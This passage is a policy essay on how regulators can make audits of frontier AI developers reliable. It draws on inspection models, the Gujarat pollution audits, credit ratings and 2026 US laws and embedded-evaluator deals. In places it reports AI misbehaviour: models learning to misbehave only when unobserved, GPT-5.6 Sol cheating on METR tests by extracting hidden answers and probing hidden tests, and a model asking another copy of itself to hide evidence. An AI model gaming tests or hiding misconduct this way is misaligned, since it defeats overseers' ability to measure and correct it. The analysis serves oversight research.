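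Neither a higher fine nor a whistleblower can help here, because nobody at the developer knows about the danger. At Volkswagen, by contrast, several people must have known about the defeat device, and any of them could have exposed it.

A developer's choices can still make such behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer finds misbehaviour in 100 models and retrains each until its tests no longer detect any. The retraining removes the misbehaviour from 90 models but teaches the other ten to misbehave only when nobody is checking. All 100 now have the same test results. The regulator faces both hidden action, because it can't see how the developer chose to train the models, and shared ignorance, because neither of them knows which ten are dangerous.

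### How capable is GPT-5.6 Sol?

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's behavior can affect a test result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

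The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

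| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task within the rules, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the ability to find a loophole is as good as the ability to do the work. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

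If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed by the first method and failed by the other two. METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research and couldn't fully automate AI research. Without a reliable measurement of its own, METR had to base these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

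The model did the cheating, and OpenAI wasn't trying to deceive its auditor, METR. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, since a company that notices and reports crude misbehaviour would probably notice worse kinds too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that a traditional test before release can't determine whether they have, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

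This reasoning makes a model's record hard for a regulator to interpret. Visible cheating is a bad sign about the model, but it also suggests that the developer's monitoring works. A clean record could mean either that the problem is gone or that it is better hidden.

### Secret tests, surprise audits and checks after release

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them, but a developer can record any questions the auditor sends to its computers. If a regulator draws 100 questions at random from the same pool of 1,000 for each audit, a developer will have seen about 65% of the pool after ten audits. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good and makes it harder for a developer to contest a failure.

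The regulator can write new questions, but that takes time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that they often need at least 20.

Secret audit dates work well for firms that report regularly, as the benchmark showed, and the regulator can still announce its audit rule, as in Maschler's inspection game. But the regulator can't surprise a developer with a pre-release audit, because the developer chooses when to ask for permission.

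After release, a regulator could check how a model behaves in real use by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending requests that look like everyone else's. Detecting that a model misbehaves 3% of the time in real use, compared with 1% under test, takes about 770 conversations in each setting, which is affordable. Rare dangers take far more conversations to detect. Tests for the worst dangers are also hard to disguise, because a detailed request for help with a nerve agent looks like either a test or a crime. Regulators can't use this method on a model that a company uses only internally, because it has no customer accounts.

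Such checks can restore deterrence even if they are weak. Suppose gaming has reduced d to 0.2, and the regulator audits every report before release. Lying still gains the developer 20 on average. If a later check exposes one in twelve of the lies that got through, and the developer pays the fine of 300 for each, that gain disappears. If the regulator audited only 31% of reports, later checks would have to expose 27% of the lies that got through. The public would still suffer any harm that occurred before the lies were exposed.

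The developer pays that fine only if the regulator can show that the developer knew about the danger. A deliberate defeat device helps prove this, since there is little other reason to build one. American law also bans the device itself. Yacobucci lists cases going back to the 1970s, including one against Volkswagen in 1973, so the ban didn't stop manufacturers from trying. After the 2015 scandal, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its programme and warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests.

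A similar ban for AI would have to distinguish a developer that built a test detector from one whose model had learned by itself to recognise tests. A regulator could instead require developers to run the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as real use, and to report any difference in the results. A difference would reveal a problem whatever caused it, but none would appear if the model also recognised the disguised version as a test.

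## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor can find a danger and keep quiet about it. The running example has treated the auditor as part of the regulator, but many auditors are private firms chosen and paid by the companies they audit. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Jean Tirole, 1986) adds a supervisor, who plays the auditor's role, to the principal-agent model. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent that the principal doesn't have. The supervisor can't forge this evidence but can hide it, and the agent may pay to keep it hidden.

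Hiding evidence lowers the detection probability, just as gaming a test does. In the running example, no audit rate deters lying if the auditor hides more than about 69% of the dangers it finds.

### When an auditor reports what it finds

Suppose a developer replaces any auditor that fails its system, and its future business is worth f = 5 to the auditor. The regulator asks somebody else to repeat a share s of the audits that ended in a pass. If a recheck shows that the auditor hid a danger, the auditor loses L = 50. Reporting the danger costs the auditor f, and hiding it costs sL on average, so the auditor is honest if

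sL ≥ f

With these values s must be at least 5/50, so rechecking one audit in ten is enough. If the recheck finds only 80% of dangers, as the audit does, the regulator needs to recheck one in eight. At the audit rate that deters lying, the example has 25 audits for every hundred developers, so rechecking one in eight raises the cost only from 10 to 11.25 per developer.

An auditor with ten clients worth 5 each might lose 50 if the regulator took away its licence. In general, an auditor with n equal clients stays honest if the regulator rechecks one pass in n. That means one in four for an auditor with four clients, and every pass for an auditor with only one, because it would lose that client anyway by being honest. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so an auditor that specialises in them may have very few clients.

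A developer can also offer the auditor more than its normal fees. If exposure of a lie would cost the developer a release worth 100 and a fine of 300, it would pay up to 400 for the auditor's silence. With a probability s that a recheck exposes the lie anyway, the most it would pay falls to (1 − s) × 400. If a recheck always finds the danger, an auditor with 50 to lose will refuse the bribe only if the regulator rechecks at least 89% of passes. For an auditor with 1,000 to lose, the minimum is 29%, but it rises to 76% if the fine for lying is 3,000 instead of 300, because the developer would then pay up to 3,100 for silence before allowing for rechecks. Becker's case for high fines and few checks is therefore weaker when a developer can bribe the auditor.

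Tirole proposes paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. In the example, the regulator would offer a 400 reward for each proven lie. It would rarely have to pay, because developers who expected the auditor to claim the reward wouldn't lie. However, a reward tempts auditors to exaggerate. Tirole rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence, but an AI evaluation often depends on the evaluator's judgement.

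An auditor can also save the 40 that an audit costs by passing the system without examining it. If the threat of audits keeps every developer honest, these passes will all be correct, and rechecking the verdicts will find nothing wrong. The regulator therefore has to recheck the auditor's measurements and records too. Even if these rechecks always expose skipped work, an auditor with 50 to lose will do the work only if the regulator rechecks at least 80% of its audits. It can take many more rechecks to make auditors examine systems than to make them report their findings truthfully.

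### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Normally each factory chooses and pays its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system, and the rest kept the old one.

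Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the rechecks.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old false reports.

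The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator knew how much they polluted.

In the model, random assignment reduces f, because a factory can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Rechecks raise s. The fixed fee pays for the work, and the bonus gives auditors a reason to do it well. But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have had little effect if factories had still chosen their auditors, as might random assignment without rechecks. The bonus came a year later, so it can't explain improvements in the first year.

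More inspections alone did much less. In another experiment with the same regulator, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the four researchers doubled the rate of inspection at some factories by adding visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. They suggest this was because the regulator was already good at targeting extreme polluters, so the extra visits found few of them.

The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again within weeks and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A regulator that punished every disagreement would therefore also punish honest auditors. The regulator could more safely recheck narrower results, such as how often a model answered a fixed set of questions.

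### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the opposite arrangement. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission that investigated the crash for Congress, 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

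The agencies' models also underestimated how likely house prices were to fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that many banks and investors shared. The downgrades therefore don't prove that the agencies knew the ratings were wrong.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) shows that ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest, because the seller can collect several ratings and publish only the best. The more complicated the product, the more the ratings differ. In the running example, if a developer can try three honest auditors whose errors are independent and show the regulator only the best result, a dangerous system passes 49% of the time instead of 20%. The regulator would then have to audit 49% of "safe" reports instead of 31%. Requiring auditors to report every result directly to the regulator would prevent this,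 but rechecking individual auditors would not, since none of them has lied.

The agencies had little to lose by being lenient. Scholl writes that the penalties took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost market share at once. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of 50 in ten years is equivalent to a loss of about 19 today. Even if an agency had only 5 in future fees at stake, the regulator would have to expose 26% of lenient ratings to deter leniency, compared with 10% if the penalty were immediate.

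After the 2008 crash, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to study a system that would assign credit rating agencies to securities. The commission studied it but didn't adopt it.

### Should private verifiers compete?

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.) The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as few fraudulent transactions at banks or few accidents involving self-driving cars. Each private regulator decides how to achieve them, and the government audits its results. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't translate their goals into technical rules fast enough, and that when industry bodies write the rules, they make political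 choices without answering to voters. They expect competition among private regulators to produce better methods of regulation, which they think the public sector is unlikely to develop.

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a related plan for "independent verification organisations". As Scholl describes it, developers opt in, and certification partly protects them from liability. These verifiers also lack the power to impose real penalties on their own customers, which Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators.

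Scholl objects that developers will choose whichever verifier is fastest and cheapest while still meeting the government's minimum. A verifier that did more would lose customers. Buyers might not correct this, because some would prefer a verifier that interfered less with the product, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

Defenders of the idea rely on the licence. Hadfield and Clark want governments to write rules that protect competition and the verifiers' integrity. Fathom argues that a government should be able to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves unreliable in practice. The threat of revocation makes L large in the model, because an auditor with many clients could lose them all by being too lenient with one.

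How well this works depends on how soon the government can tell that a verifier is too lenient. A bank's fraud rate shows within months whether its private regulator is any good. But suppose a lenient verifier passes ten dangerous AI systems a year, each with one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe. The first catastrophe would take about a century on average. For risks like these, the government has to recheck the verifier's work, which requires much of the technical skill it hoped to get from the market.

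The government must also be willing to revoke a licence. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. If a regulator would revoke a licence in only one in four proven cases, an auditor with 50 to lose behaves as if it had 12.5 to lose, and the regulator has to recheck 40% of passes instead of 10%.

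Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The regulator could preserve competition by giving more assignments to the verifiers whose findings hold up best in rechecks. They would compete on accuracy, much as the Gujarat auditors did for their bonus. This too needs a regulator that can judge accuracy, so it suits a government that can check a sample of the work but can't do all of it.

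### Which audits should the government do itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who designed the tests, who collected the evidence and who judged it in nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. They included the regimes for certifying aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, company accounts and approving medical software.

Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where the auditor had to see sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries with only a few firms. In aviation, public bodies played a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body judged only the auditors.

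Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs, under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues compare what governments do but don't measure whether it works. They assume a regime works well when the auditor suits the industry's conditions. The nine cases can't test that assumption, because a government may also take over an audit in response to a past scandal.

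The model supports the recommendation for a different reason. A public auditor keeps its budget even if it fails a system, so it has no future fees at stake. It also has less need to attract clients by being lenient, which matters most where there are so few clients that losing a licence is not a serious threat. But its staff may hope to work for a developer later, at several times their salary, and that hope can make the person who signs the report as lenient as the prospect of another contract would.

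### American arrangements in 2026

| Arrangement | Must developers hire an auditor? | What can a lenient auditor lose? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The audit rules set no penalty for the auditor | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | State designation as a verifier | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | State registration | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
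| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers would need continuing assessments | Federal licence | Bill, referred to House committees in July 2026 |
| White House accord | Signatories promise an external auditor | Nothing, under the accord itself | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still let the result decide whether it hires the auditor again next year, so f remains above zero. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which puts their reputation at risk, but the audit rules include no rechecks. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted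 copy of the report and send one to the state.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework. An honest auditor could therefore pass a company that follows a weak framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

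California's two laws regulate the auditors instead. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include misleading audit reports and conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, again as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, so the law is a partial test of Fathom's idea.

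The legislature removed much of what Fathom's plan offered developers. An early version of SB 813 made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later version created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This makes a lenient verifier less valuable to developers. If a dangerous system has a 30% chance of causing provable harm and the damages are 1,000, a complete defence would save its developer 300 on average. Without that protection, fewer developers may volunteer for an audit.

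Under the other law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text doesn't, so an auditor can still hope for one. (Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.)

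AB 1405 requires no rechecks, but it gives auditors' employees some protection for reporting misconduct. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an audit. If one hidden danger in ten led to a complaint and then to removal from the register, an auditor with ten equal clients would have just enough reason to be honest. But the agency must first give the auditor a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. An auditor that expects to keep its registration by correcting its report has much less to lose.

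The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of licensing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers, and developers who broke the transparency and reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for one violation that continued for a year. A verifier that lost its federal licence could lose its whole American business. But if three verifiers shared six very large developers equally, each would have two clients, and the government would have to recheck half of all passes. The government might also hesitate to close one of only three verifiers.

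According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including auditing, so it could displace the Illinois audit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July, and in September Representative Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The law doesn't stop a signatory from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. The main protections are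 the auditor's reputation and the embarrassment of a public dismissal.

### Evaluators' money and capacity

Evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as fees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A nonprofit that charges nothing can have the same worry, since it can't evaluate models without access to them. In the model, f has to include the value of that access.

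Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told the station that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But a fund doesn't remove the conflict of interest if developers still choose the evaluators, because lenient evaluators will be chosen more often and collect more from the fund. If a regulator assigns the evaluators and guarantees their fees, it matters less that the money comes from the developer. At least in the model, then, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. The Gujarat experiment changed both, so it can't confirm this.

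In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on standards for their profession. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want evaluators to control what they publish, and they suggest that developers give several groups at once as much access as the company's own safety staff. Two evaluators can check each other's work. Suppose the second is honest and finds 80% of dangers, and the first would lose 50 if caught hiding one. The first then expects to lose 40 by hiding a danger, eight times the future fees at stake. But if each expects the other to keep quiet, neither has this reason to report a danger.

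A legal duty to audit would bring evaluators more work but might not improve its quality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. He and his colleagues also warn that a proper evaluation requires experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health.

It isn't clear whether enough such experts are available. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the law in the Illinois House, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is more plausible for checking whether a company follows its written procedures than for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large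 as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI audits, though they call their figures rough approximations.

Supervising auditors costs money even if the government never rechecks their audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of that law at $5–10 million a year, for a programme that enrolled auditors and took complaints about them. Rechecks would cost extra. If five developers each had one audit a year, rechecking one audit in ten would mean one recheck every two years on average, but the government would need to keep qualified people available all the time.

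A shortage of specialists also limits random assignment. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors who are assigned work according to their expertise, and a regulator could choose at random from those qualified for each test. But if only one organisation can test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, the developer will know in advance who the auditor is, and the regulator will have nobody else to recheck the results.

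## What do inside access and redacted reports let outsiders conclude?

The developer decides what an assessor can see and what the assessor can publish, which limits what the assessor and the public can judge. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders work inside their companies, and the arguments since then have mostly been about these limits on access and publication.

### What each kind of access adds

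An assessor with black-box access can send a model requests and see how it responds. An assessor with the model's weights can do things that no customer can, such as retraining a copy to stop refusing requests, which shows what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards. The assessor can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, although the methods for this are still immature.

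Training records show how the model came to behave as it does. If the developer retrained a deceptive model until it passed the tests, the records would still show how often it had misbehaved and what the developer did about it. They would also show how many times the developer ran a test before publishing the result.

Interviews help an assessor understand the records and learn which ones to ask for. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI's help (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An assessor couldn't have learned this from benchmark scores alone.

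Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, at a time when outsiders seldom had much more. Anthropic and OpenAI now show some assessors internal records and let them talk to staff, so that argument has largely prevailed. But an assessor can have this deeper access without having black-box access. METR's assessment at Anthropic drew on records and interviews, and according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

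### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They put in roughly half a person-year of work and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

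In his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

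METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark figures below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
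| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of analysis matters at least as much, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

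METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and to list what it couldn't describe. The list includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR had seen no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, an important finding that readers can hardly check without those details.

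In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defended them on two grounds. He argued that the exact causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but a company would also give them if the evidence embarrassed it, and only someone who has read the evidence can tell whether that is the case. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

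Redactions can leave readers with much less to take on trust than they did in the November report. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessors could state that, except where they noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to their conclusions.

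### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought it would have been more informative to call the figure roughly two than to call it less than two.

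The public sentence would also have been true if the figure had been 1.3. Like other coarse messages, it placed the figure in a range without showing that Anthropic's own estimate was at the top of that range.

METR's November estimate doesn't prove the August sentence false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, whatever caused the change. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's estimate was also for October, when Anthropic had newer models.

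METR complained about the impression that the public version gave, saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

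Readers without the private version had to guess what the public one left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz judged the August report favorably, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Unlike METR, he was not in a position to test that presumption.

An assessor can accept a developer's conclusion even when it finds the developer's evidence inadequate, as METR did in a May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research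 since its release.

A regulator that heard only that METR agreed might have concluded that Anthropic's methods were sound and relied on the same kind of survey for the next model. Anthropic later revised its case. METR reviewed the new version too, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the public report.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

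McCandlish stressed that the study of Anthropic's research pace began before the company's embedded programme and is separate from it. The programme dates from September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, the day Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

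Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator's computers could also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

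Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators' access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. OpenAI negotiated separately with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

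| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier gets | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it may publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Same rights as the second tier |
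| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice; four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI (Transluce) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only on narrow grounds, but it could redact anything non-public in the study of its research pace.

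METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than an audit.

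Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators inside access because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and give the public reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

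Critics of Anthropic's programme mostly object to its size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams who draw on decades of established practice. The investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

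Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to its terms. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that an assessment isn't independent if the company has the final say on much of what assessors may investigate. thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious omission for a regulator, because an assessor can learn a lot about one training run without learning whether the company would delay a release after a bad result.

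### What employees may tell an assessor

Under the arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The paper calls the right to describe the limits of Apollo's own work "meta-transparency".

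Attestation helps by turning one employee's remark into a statement by the company, which has more serious consequences if it is wrong. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report when no document confirms it. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something doesn't know what it was or why OpenAI declined. The remark may have been damaging or mistaken, or OpenAI's lawyers may have been cautious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced the programme, and a company facing a lawsuit may be slow to attest even to harmless facts.

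OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

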